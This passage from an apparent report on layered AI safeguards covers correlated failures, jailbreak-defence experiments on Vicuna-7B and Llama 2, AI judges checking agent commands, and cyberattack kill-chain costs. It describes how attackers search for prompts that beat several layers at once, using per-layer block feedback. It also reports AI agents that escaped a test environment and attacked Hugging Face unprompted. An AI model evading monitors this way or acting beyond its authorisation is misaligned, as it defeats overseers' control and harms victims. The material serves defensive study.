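If both miss rates are 0.1, each standard deviation is 0.3 and their product is 0.09. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Of every 100 attacks that get past the first layer, 55 also get past the second, compared with 10 if the layers failed independently.

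The second layer still stops 45 of those 100 attacks, so it may well be worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use the same formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and stress that a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without removing it.

Two layers' misses can overlap completely even when the correlation between them looks low, if the miss rates are far apart. If one layer misses 1% of attacks and the other 10%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.30. At that value, every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the worse one, so the worse layer adds nothing.

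### One fault that defeats every layer

Layers can also fail together because of a common cause, such as a software update that switches off two classifiers at once. Suppose a shared fault defeats both layers with a chance of *c*, and they fail independently the rest of the time. Then:

P(both miss) = c + (1 − c) p₁p₂

The table shows the result for a shared fault with a chance of 1%.

| Miss rate of each layer without the fault | Joint miss rate, no shared fault | Joint miss rate, 1% shared fault |
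|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.99% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

Making both layers ten times better, from a 10% miss rate to 1%, roughly halves the joint miss rate. Another tenfold improvement has almost no effect, because nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared fault. A third layer wouldn't help much either unless it keeps working when the fault occurs, so the company would do better to look for the fault.

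Reliability engineers often describe common causes with a *beta factor*, the share of a layer's failures whose cause also makes the other layers fail. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and the beta factor is 10%, common causes alone make both miss 0.1% of attacks. That is ten times the 0.01% expected if the layers failed independently.

### Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques

Reasoning can suggest where layers might fail together before anyone measures it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried this for alignment techniques, which are meant to make an AI system itself behave well. They left out monitoring and other controls around a finished system, so their comparison is more relevant to loss of control than to misuse. They chose seven techniques:

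- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training favours answers like those they rated highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI model gives some or all of the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
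- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

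They also chose seven failure modes, conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. For each of the 49 combinations, they used the technique's design and the published research to judge whether the condition would undermine it. RLHF, for example, depends on people who can tell good answers from bad ones, so they expected it to fail for systems far more capable than people. They saw no risk of collusion between AI systems in RLHF, because only humans give the feedback. The table rearranges their verdicts by failure mode.

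| Failure mode | Techniques that suffer from it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The technique costs too much, so developers don't use it | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | none |
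| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | none |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | none |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | all except Scientist AI | none |

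RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest safeguards to add to current models, but they share five failure modes. A developer who relies on all three has much less protection than three independent safeguards would provide. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. But they knew of no highly capable general system that uses debate, and nobody knows whether the two techniques would work together.

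These results rest entirely on the two researchers' judgement, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their table and text disagree in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Two techniques can share a failure mode without their failures being correlated, because the condition that causes it may never arise, or may ruin one technique and only weaken the other. Cost is a different kind of problem, since a technique that is too expensive fails by going unused. The amount of overlap also depends partly on which techniques were selected, because three of the seven train a model on feedback in similar ways. The comparison is most useful for deciding which combinations to test.

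### Independently written programs

In the 1980s, software engineers tested the assumption that programs written by different teams fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program for the same job, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson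 then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

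*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions voting together. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been at most about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, more than 20 times lower than the observed rate.

Critics replied that more rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that no controlled experiment had shown this, and that a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method the critics favoured, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. They found that programs could fail together without containing the same mistake. Many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the code.

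Programs written by AI models seem to have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues that covered 12 models and 224 programming problems. Taking a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Hard requests

One explanation for joint failures is that some cases are harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown mathematically in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together.

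The same can happen with AI safeguards. Suppose 20% of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and two classifiers catch every easy request but each independently miss half of the hard ones. Each classifier then misses 10% of all harmful requests. A quarter of the hard requests get past both, which is 5% of all harmful requests, while multiplying the two overall miss rates would predict only 1%. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, even though the classifiers share no parts, data or faults.

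The cause makes little difference to an attacker, who only needs requests that get past both classifiers. In this example, sending only hard requests would raise the attacker's success rate from 5% to 25%, even though the classifiers share no fault.

When classifiers miss the same requests, the best fix depends on the cause. If the classifiers share a fault, such as a gap in their shared training examples, an engineer can repair it or replace one of them. If the requests are hard to recognise, a new classifier that reads the same text will probably miss many of them too. The engineer could add a safeguard that uses other information, such as who the customer is, or train the classifiers specifically on hard cases.

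### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper, from August 2026, measured joint failure in safeguards against jailbreaks. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that is fairly easy to jailbreak:

- a guard model, which is a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers;
- two probes that look for signs of harm in the chatbot's internal activity;
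- two filters that look for unusual text;
- an added instruction that encourages the chatbot to refuse;
- a method that tries several slightly altered copies of the request and follows the majority of the responses.

An automated attack searched for ways to get the chatbot to answer 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The search adapted to each safeguard in turn, and the researchers ran it three times. An automated grader labeled each answer as harmful or not, and one of the researchers checked some of the labels.

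Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the altered copies reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards had no measurable effect.

The pairs of safeguards had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked too much for its correlations to be informative. These figures are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because repeated runs of the attack with no safeguards had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that level. Most of the correlation came from the requests themselves. After the researchers allowed for how easily the unprotected chatbot answered each request, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

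Two of the safeguards tested on the same 800 prompts had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always including the unprotected model in such a comparison.

The researchers also attacked combinations of safeguards. The table's third column is the share of requests that beat every safeguard in a combination when the researchers attacked each safeguard separately.

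| Combination | Best safeguard alone | Expected from separate attacks | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Probe and added instruction | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Text filter and altered copies | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone. The six safeguards together did slightly better than the best single one, but 57% of attacks still succeeded, compared with the roughly 14% predicted by multiplying the attack success rates for each safeguard.

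Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the last two columns to interactions between the safeguards, but chance variation in the search may explain much of it, at least for the pairs. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, two runs against the unprotected chatbot would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to lower the success rate from 74% to about 67%, which is close to what the table shows for the probes. Either way, a developer who calculates a combined rate from separate tests will probably be too optimistic.

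The layers also raised the chatbot's refusal rate on the benchmark's harmless requests, from 8% with no safeguards to 83% with all seven. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the chatbot with all seven safeguards answered only two.

The researchers repeated the tests on Llama 2, which is harder to jailbreak, but the attack succeeded too rarely to compare the correlations. The six safeguards without the guard model let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 1.3% expected from testing each one separately and 5.3% for the best safeguard alone. Both chatbots are small, old models, and the attacks used single messages, so the figures may not apply to the systems that large AI companies run today. The method is also least informative about the best safeguards, because they produce few failures to compare.

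### Fixed rules and AI judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) studies programs that check an AI agent's commands before they run and block any that look dangerous, such as one that would delete a database. Yang compared a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules with four AI judges (one GPT model and three Claude models). The test set had 1,119 actions from three collections, and 560 of those actions deserved blocking. Each layer judged every action separately.

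The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 1.4% of the actions, and both missed 1.3%. A second judge also missed 10.5%. If the two judges' misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses.

Yang turns such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

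n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so they protect about as well as 1.3 independent judges would. Across all pairs, two judges protected as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers would, and the rules plus one judge as well as 1.9 to 2.1.

These ranges count an action as missed if a layer refers it to a human instead of blocking it. The GPT judge missed 9.8% of dangerous actions under this rule, but 1.4% if referrals count as catches. Five of Yang's conclusions also depend on how referrals are counted. A company that has nobody to handle referrals should count them as misses.

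Yang also measured what the rules or a fourth judge add to a group of three judges. Across the four possible groups, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the group had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. With referrals counted as catches, the figures were 31 and 21. An additional set of rules reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that the judges had missed, so a layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds.

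Using a judge from another company made little difference. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the collections, and it was about as closely correlated with the other judges as they were with one another. Studies of AI judges outside security have similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and shared errors remained when the judges differed in model family, prompt style or training seed.

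Yang's result for the rules is encouraging but limited. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a stricter test failed to establish that they were independent. All three collections came from the project that built the rules, and on the one furthest from their intended use, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Yang also tested 558 risky commands from another team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Estimates of how much of the judges' correlation was due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%.

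### Attackers who search for the overlap

Yang used a fixed set of actions that nobody had changed to get past the safeguards. A real attacker would change them, and one who knew the rules could write a dangerous command that matches none of the rules. The correlation shows how often the layers fail together on the fixed set, but an attacker would deliberately look for cases where they do.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how much a safeguard's performance can depend on the attack. One of their text filters blocked all 100 prompts from one kind of attack and none of the 100 from another. A probe stopped 89% of plain harmful requests but none that the search had adapted to it. The guard model let through 3% of the first attack but 19% when an AI model rewrote the requests, even though this second attack made only a thirtieth as many attempts. Layers that look independent against one attacker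 may not be independent against another, so Alotaibi and Ahmed advise reporting every such estimate with the attack that produced it.

An attacker learns from failed attempts, especially if the system reveals which layer blocked the prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 gets past each of two independent layers. If every failure looks the same, the attacker needs about 10,000 attempts on average to find a prompt that gets past both. If the attacker can see which layer blocked each prompt and solve the two problems separately, about 200 attempts may be enough. Real searches fall in between, because a change that gets a prompt past one layer may make the other block it. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that researchers have already defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

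A company can make an attacker's search harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks a request, though innocent users then don't learn what went wrong. Suspending accounts after repeated refusals also makes each attempt riskier for the attacker.

### Making layers more independent and checking the result

The best way to make layers more independent is probably to have them rely on different information. A prompt that gets past an output classifier, for example, has no effect on an identity check or a DNA supplier's screening. Two classifiers from different companies still rely on the same text, and Yang's results suggest they will often miss the same things.

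The layers should also have as little in common as possible, including training data, servers and the staff who can switch them off. A new layer has to be effective too, since one that lets almost everything through adds little, however independent it is.

Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring them together. Both 2026 studies suggest how to do the measuring:

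1. Run every layer on the same attacks, and record each verdict even if another layer has already blocked the attack. Otherwise nobody will know what the later layers would have done.
2. Compare the number of joint misses with the number that multiplication predicts.
3. Include the unprotected model and repeat the attacks, to see how much of the correlation appears without any safeguards.
4. Compare easy and hard requests separately. If the correlation disappears within each group, difficulty is the likely cause.
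5. Have people or programs attack the complete system in more than one way, and use the result in the kill chain instead of a figure calculated from separate tests.
6. Measure how many harmless requests the complete system refuses.

Engineers can look for common causes of failure by switching off one component at a time in a test copy of the system and seeing which layers stop working. This can reveal a shared server or score that the design documents don't mention.

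Testing can't prove that safeguards fail independently when joint failures are very rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, makes this point about software whose failure could kill people. The failure rates for AI safeguards are less extreme, but confirming them still takes many tests. Two independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks would jointly miss 0.01%. If a company runs 560 attacks and sees no joint misses, it can say with 95% confidence only that the joint miss rate is below about 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate expected if the layers are independent. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 attacks without a joint miss, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. Until then, the analyst should use 0.5% in the kill chain.

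## Deciding where another safeguard would do most

A company with money for one more safeguard has to choose which step to put it on. The formula for the whole route doesn't help, because it multiplies the step probabilities, and halving any one of them halves the total. For example, if a route has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02, the total is 0.009. A safeguard that stops half of the attempts reduces the total to 0.0045 whichever step it guards.

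The formula does distinguish between steps when AI makes one of them easier. The step at 0.9 can rise only to 1, which would increase the attack's overall chance of success by a ninth. The step at 0.02 could in principle become 50 times as likely to succeed, which would make the whole attack 50 times as likely to succeed. A step like this is a bottleneck, meaning it is so difficult for attackers that making it easier would change the overall risk.

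Bottlenecks show where a new model would help attackers most. To decide where to put a safeguard, the analyst also has to consider what it would cost, whether attackers could get around it, how long it would keep working as models improve, and how much warning it would give.

### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

The fullest published method comes from Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) start from what an attack costs the attacker. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which has kept many people from trying. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could greatly reduce the cost of such steps. To track this, they propose choosing a basket of typical attacks and repeatedly estimating what it would cost to carry them out, much as economists track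 the price of a basket of goods to measure inflation.

To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. State-linked hackers had used Google's Gemini model to research their targets, for instance, and other users had wanted help with writing malicious code or finding sensitive documents in large collections. The team added records of break-ins from the security firm Mandiant and a public database of major incidents. They then chose kinds of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. This left seven:

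- phishing, which tricks people with false messages;
- malware, such as ransomware;
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields;
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker;
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in web pages.

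Records of real misuse keep the basket of attacks close to what attackers do, but they have gaps. Logs of Gemini's use don't cover what people do with models on their own computers. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence of AI's effect on each step of the kill chain. They found that most reports of real attacks describe only the final damage, which makes AI appear to help mainly with the last step.

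To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues picked 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Ten Google specialists in offensive security studied two attacks each. For every phase, they estimated the days of work and the money a Google security expert of average skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. They gave ranges and stated how confident they were, and a colleague reviewed or compared the estimates. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

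| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Costs rank the steps in a way that probabilities don't, because costs add up instead of multiplying. On these averages, a model that made weaponization free would cut attackers' costs by 36%, while one that made installation free would cut them by 3%. A safeguard that doubled the cost of weaponization would likewise make the attack 36% more expensive, while one that doubled the cost of installation would add only 3%.

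The ranking depends on some debatable choices. A phase can pass the 10% mark and still cost less than average, since each of seven equally expensive phases would take 14% of the total. A single case, SolarWinds, raises the average cost of the last phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The imagined attacker is a Google employee, who may find it easy to do things that would stop most criminals. The estimates also describe attacks that worked, so a phase that is cheap to attempt but usually fails would look like a minor obstacle.

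The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the bottlenecks, using 50 hacking puzzles from the company Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. The model had up to 30 commands per puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11 puzzles: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection and identification (40%) and at developing malware (30%), and worst at reconnaissance (11%) and exploiting flaws (6%). It often got the details of a command wrong, or kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed.

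Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model would help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but wouldn't enable breakthroughs. They also noticed that other tests of AI concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect evasion, where this model was most useful. That gives defenders a reason to look harder for intruders who are already inside.

Under the framework, the tests should measure how much a model reduces the resources an attacker needs for each phase, and defenders should judge a safeguard by how much it increases them. A solve rate is only a rough guide to either. An expert who uses a model that solves 6% of puzzles may save no time, because checking its failures could take longer than doing the work without it.

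### What newer models have changed

Exploiting flaws was Gemini 2.0 Flash's weakest skill, and later models are much better at it. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) compare two Anthropic models on the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections for the test. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In another test, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

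These results come from Anthropic, whose expert teams had very large computing budgets, and nobody outside the company has verified them. A moderately skilled criminal might achieve much less. Even so, the 2025 results are now out of date on which steps AI can help with. The experts' cost estimates are less outdated because they describe attacks without AI.

The change also affects how long some safeguards will last. A company that installs updates once a month relies on attackers needing weeks to turn a published patch into an exploit. If attackers need only an hour, the same schedule leaves the company exposed for most of the month.

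### Phishing, floods and worms

The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* look for the decisive steps by asking what limits the number of attacks, such as why criminals who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week don't carry out 2,000. One possibility is a rate-limiting step, which becomes harder the more often attackers do it, such as finding yet another company with weak security. Another is a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as police attention, which the institute calls a thermostatic effect. The institute expects an advance in AI to increase attacks significantly only if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, no thermostatic effect is important, and defenders benefit less than attackers.

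The condition about all the rate-limiting steps makes a large difference. Cheaper weaponization always saves attackers money in Rodriguez and colleagues' approach, whereas in the institute's approach, attackers who get past one bottleneck may be held up at the next.

Denial-of-service attacks illustrate this. An attacker who floods a network with generic traffic needs hijacked computers and unprotected victims who can pay. AI does little to increase the supply of either, so the institute expects this kind of attack to grow slightly at most. A subtler attack imitates real visitors, for instance by filling in forms, and somebody has to adapt it to each website. Language models can do the adapting, so the institute expects more of these subtler attacks.

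The institute finds that choosing targets and writing convincing messages are bottlenecks in targeted phishing. Attackers who want to take over more than one computer also have to move between machines, gain higher privileges and find the valuable data. The institute thought AI agents would need special training for some of this, and that such attacks might not increase substantially until AI is as capable as a human expert. Mythos Preview's later success in the AI Security Institute's simulated network suggests that these steps are weaker barriers than forecast. The forecasts rest on judgement and cover only two of the five kinds of attack the institute planned to analyse.

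Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, studied one attack in much greater depth, a worm that destroys or encrypts data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They think the main bottleneck is what they call an *elite exploit*. It must infect a computer without any action by the user, let the attacker run code remotely, give the attacker at least an administrator's powers, and work on more than 10 million systems.

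Halstead and Righetti's best evidence comes from a 2017 leak. In April of that year, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. Two worms used the leaked exploits, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The dataset they used contains no other major worm attack since 2009. The agency's analysts reportedly spent almost a year on the most important exploit, whereas criminals sell software comparable to the worms' destructive part for about $1,000.

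Their estimates for different attackers show how one unlikely step limits the chance of completing the whole attack. They give an individual professional hacker a 0.1% chance of developing an elite exploit within a year, and an 8% chance of building the rest of the worm if the exploit is already available. The chance of doing both is less than 0.01%. In their main scenario, AI enables a quarter of such hackers to develop the exploit, which would raise the chance of doing both to 2%. If AI instead made the rest of the work certain to succeed, that chance would rise to only 0.1%.

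For the most capable states, the two chances are 95% and almost 100%. Neither task is a bottleneck for them, so a safeguard that made exploits harder to write would change little. For an individual hacker, the median estimate of the four experts who answered this part of the survey was a 0% chance of building the rest of the worm. If that is right, an exploit alone wouldn't be enough for these hackers. But an AI model that can write elite exploits can probably help with the other code too.

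Halstead and Righetti also asked how likely a worm attack costing at least $10 billion would be in 2026 if AI had removed the bottleneck to this extent. The median expert said 41% and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) said 15%. Each figure is at least three times that group's estimate without further progress in AI. There were only around 20 respondents, so the figures should be read only as a rough order of magnitude. The respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm.

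When Halstead and Righetti finished their report in mid-2026, no published exploit by Mythos Preview met all four of their conditions. One met three, but too few computers use the operating system it worked on. They couldn't rule out that a model at this level, with public weights and no safeguards, would bring about their scenario.

The three analyses disagree less than they seem to, because developing an exploit is part of weaponization, which Google's experts also found to be the most expensive phase. Most of the remaining disagreement arises because the analyses measure different things. A worm's makers develop an exploit once and use it on every computer the worm reaches, but a phisher has to study each new victim. An hour of research may therefore be a small part of the cost of one phishing attack and still limit the number of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated only the cost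 of single attacks, so their estimates don't show this difference. The Golden Gate Institute also criticises them for leaving out tasks such as money laundering and for not considering how defenders would respond.

An analyst should therefore choose the measure that suits the threat. The number of attacks is a sensible measure for fraud, where harm builds up from many small losses. If one successful attack would be catastrophic, it matters more whether anyone new becomes able to carry it out.

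A bottleneck can also disappear if attackers find a way around it. Halstead and Righetti considered only worms that can't change their own code after release. The research group CleverHans has described a prototype worm containing an AI agent that works out a separate plan for each computer. Patching one flaw wouldn't stop this worm, and its makers might not need an elite exploit.

### A worked example

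The value of a safeguard depends heavily on whether attackers can go around it. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant pay invoices, and criminals try to hijack it 100 times a year. They can hide instructions in an email or in a shared document, and each method has a 0.4 chance of working. If they can try both, their chance of completing this step is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. Every attack must then get the company to pay an unfamiliar account, which works half the time. The remaining steps have a combined 0.25 chance of success.

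The whole attack has a 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.08 chance of succeeding, which amounts to eight successes a year. Each success costs $1 million.

The company considers two equally strong safeguards. A filter costing $1 million a year would stop half of the hostile emails that now work. Having staff phone suppliers before paying a new account would cost $2 million a year and stop half of the fraudulent payments that now go through.

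| Safeguard | Successful attacks per year | Loss avoided | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – | – | – |
| Email filter | 6.5 | $1.5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Telephone calls | 4 | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Both | 3.25 | $4.75 million | $3 million | $1.75 million |

The telephone calls prevent more than twice as much loss as the email filter, because they guard the step that every attacker has to complete. Even a perfect email filter would leave five successful attacks a year through shared documents. If attackers knew about the filter and had time to try only email or documents, they would all use documents, and the filter would not prevent any loss.

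The filter is worth its price on its own, but not once the company introduces the calls. It would then prevent only $0.75 million of losses, because the calls would already stop half of the attacks it catches. Two safeguards that each look worthwhile on their own may not both be worth buying, even if they fail independently.

The ranking changes if the calls stop working sooner. Suppose that after six months, criminals learn to fool the staff with artificial voices. The calls would then save only the $2 million they cost, and the filter would be the better choice. A company that expects new models to weaken a safeguard should count its benefit only for as long as the safeguard is likely to work, and include the cost of replacing it.

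These calculations assume that criminals keep making 100 attempts a year. Some might give up or choose another victim, which would help the company but not necessarily anyone else. The table also leaves out the benefit of the filter warning the company about attacks before any money moves.

### Early and late safeguards

An early warning gives a company time to close the account, alert the likely victims and tell the police, while a warning at the last step may leave it only seconds.

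But early signs are much harder to interpret, because most people who take the first step toward an attack have harmless reasons. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about software flaws and ten of them are attackers. A monitor that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. If only 500 innocent users and five attackers go on to test an exploit against a real company's server, the same monitor would flag four or five attackers and five innocent users, few enough for a small team to check. The experts and forecasters in Halstead and Righetti's survey noted that a company would struggle to tell attackers from legitimate security researchers.

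This suggests using early safeguards mainly to decide whom to watch, and blocking people later, when the evidence is stronger. But if a single answer could do most of an attack's damage, the company has to block early and accept that it will sometimes refuse an innocent user.

Early safeguards are often easier to avoid as well. If one chatbot refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another chatbot or a textbook. There may be fewer alternatives later in the attack, as with the payment in the worked example.

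WannaCry shows the limits of both early and late safeguards. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw in March 2017, two months before the worm appeared, but many users hadn't installed it. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher happened to find a switch in the worm's code that stopped it from encrypting more computers, but by then it had spread around the world. Against an attack this fast, a late safeguard has to work automatically, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network or by keeping backups that the worm can't reach.

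### Barriers outside the AI company

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's safeguards, but DNA suppliers can still screen orders, banks can hold suspicious payments, and software makers can fix flaws. These outside safeguards are especially valuable if capable open models are likely to appear within the plan's lifetime.

The limits on cybercrime that the Golden Gate Institute describes are also outside AI companies' control. Criminals may run out of suitable victims, the public may become harder to fool, and the police may make more arrests. But the institute expects the police to respond strongly only after attacks have become much worse. Although that can limit fraud, it is too late to prevent an attack that would be catastrophic the first time.

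Defenders can also prepare before a model becomes public. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to compare three policies for a model that could help with elite exploits:

- The developer publishes the weights immediately, without safeguards.
- The developer keeps the weights private, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and protects it against jailbreaks.
- The developer gives large software companies and vetted security researchers an unrestricted version for four months, and then publishes the weights.

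The median expert and the median superforecaster thought private weights and early access would each reduce the risk compared with immediate publication, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many thought refusals would stop individual hackers but not capable groups, which could bypass them or steal the weights. Several doubted that four months would be enough to find and fix so many flaws, and some argued that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel the benefit.

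That last objection seems too strong. A flaw that defenders fix during the four months stays fixed on every computer that installs the update, even after attackers get the model. But attackers can keep using the model to look for flaws the defenders missed, so a head start helps most if defenders find the dangerous flaws first. Guo and colleagues also recommend early access for defenders, partly because they expect AI to favour attackers in the short term. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, which it first offered to about 150 vetted organisations.

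Early access also helps only if people install the resulting patches. About 400 million computers had the flaw that WannaCry later exploited. Microsoft released a patch two months before the attack, but the worm succeeded because so many computers still didn't have it. A government with money for one more safeguard against worms might therefore prevent more harm by helping hospitals and small companies install updates quickly than by paying for a better filter on one company's chatbot.

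## Checking the analysis against real incidents

An analyst can compare a kill chain with real attacks, two of which have unusually detailed first-hand reports. In 2025, state-backed spies used Anthropic's model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first case is misuse, and the second is loss of control, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

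### Rebuilding an incident as a chain

The analyst works through the incident in five stages:

1. Date each step, and note who supplied the date and from what records.
2. List the safeguards that should have acted at each step, including those that belonged to the victim or to other companies.
3. Record what happened to each safeguard. It may have been *absent*, *switched off*, *defeated* (it was running and the attack got past it) or *ignored* (it gave a warning and the attack continued anyway). Some safeguards will have worked, and the fate of others will be unknown.
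4. Mark where the sequence stopped and what stopped it.
5. Compare the result with any chain that somebody drew before the incident.

The third-stage labels matter because different failures need different repairs. A better classifier won't help if staff switch it off for the same kind of work next time, and a new alarm adds little at a company that didn't act on the last one. The analyst should mark an entry "unknown" rather than guess, because a guess in the table will later look like a finding.

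### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company labels GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. The operators had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that split the work among several copies of Claude.

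| Phase | Claude's part | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | very little | name the targets |
| 2. Reconnaissance | nearly all | none reported |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | nearly all | approve the break-in |
| 4. Collecting credentials and spreading | nearly all | approve access to sensitive systems |
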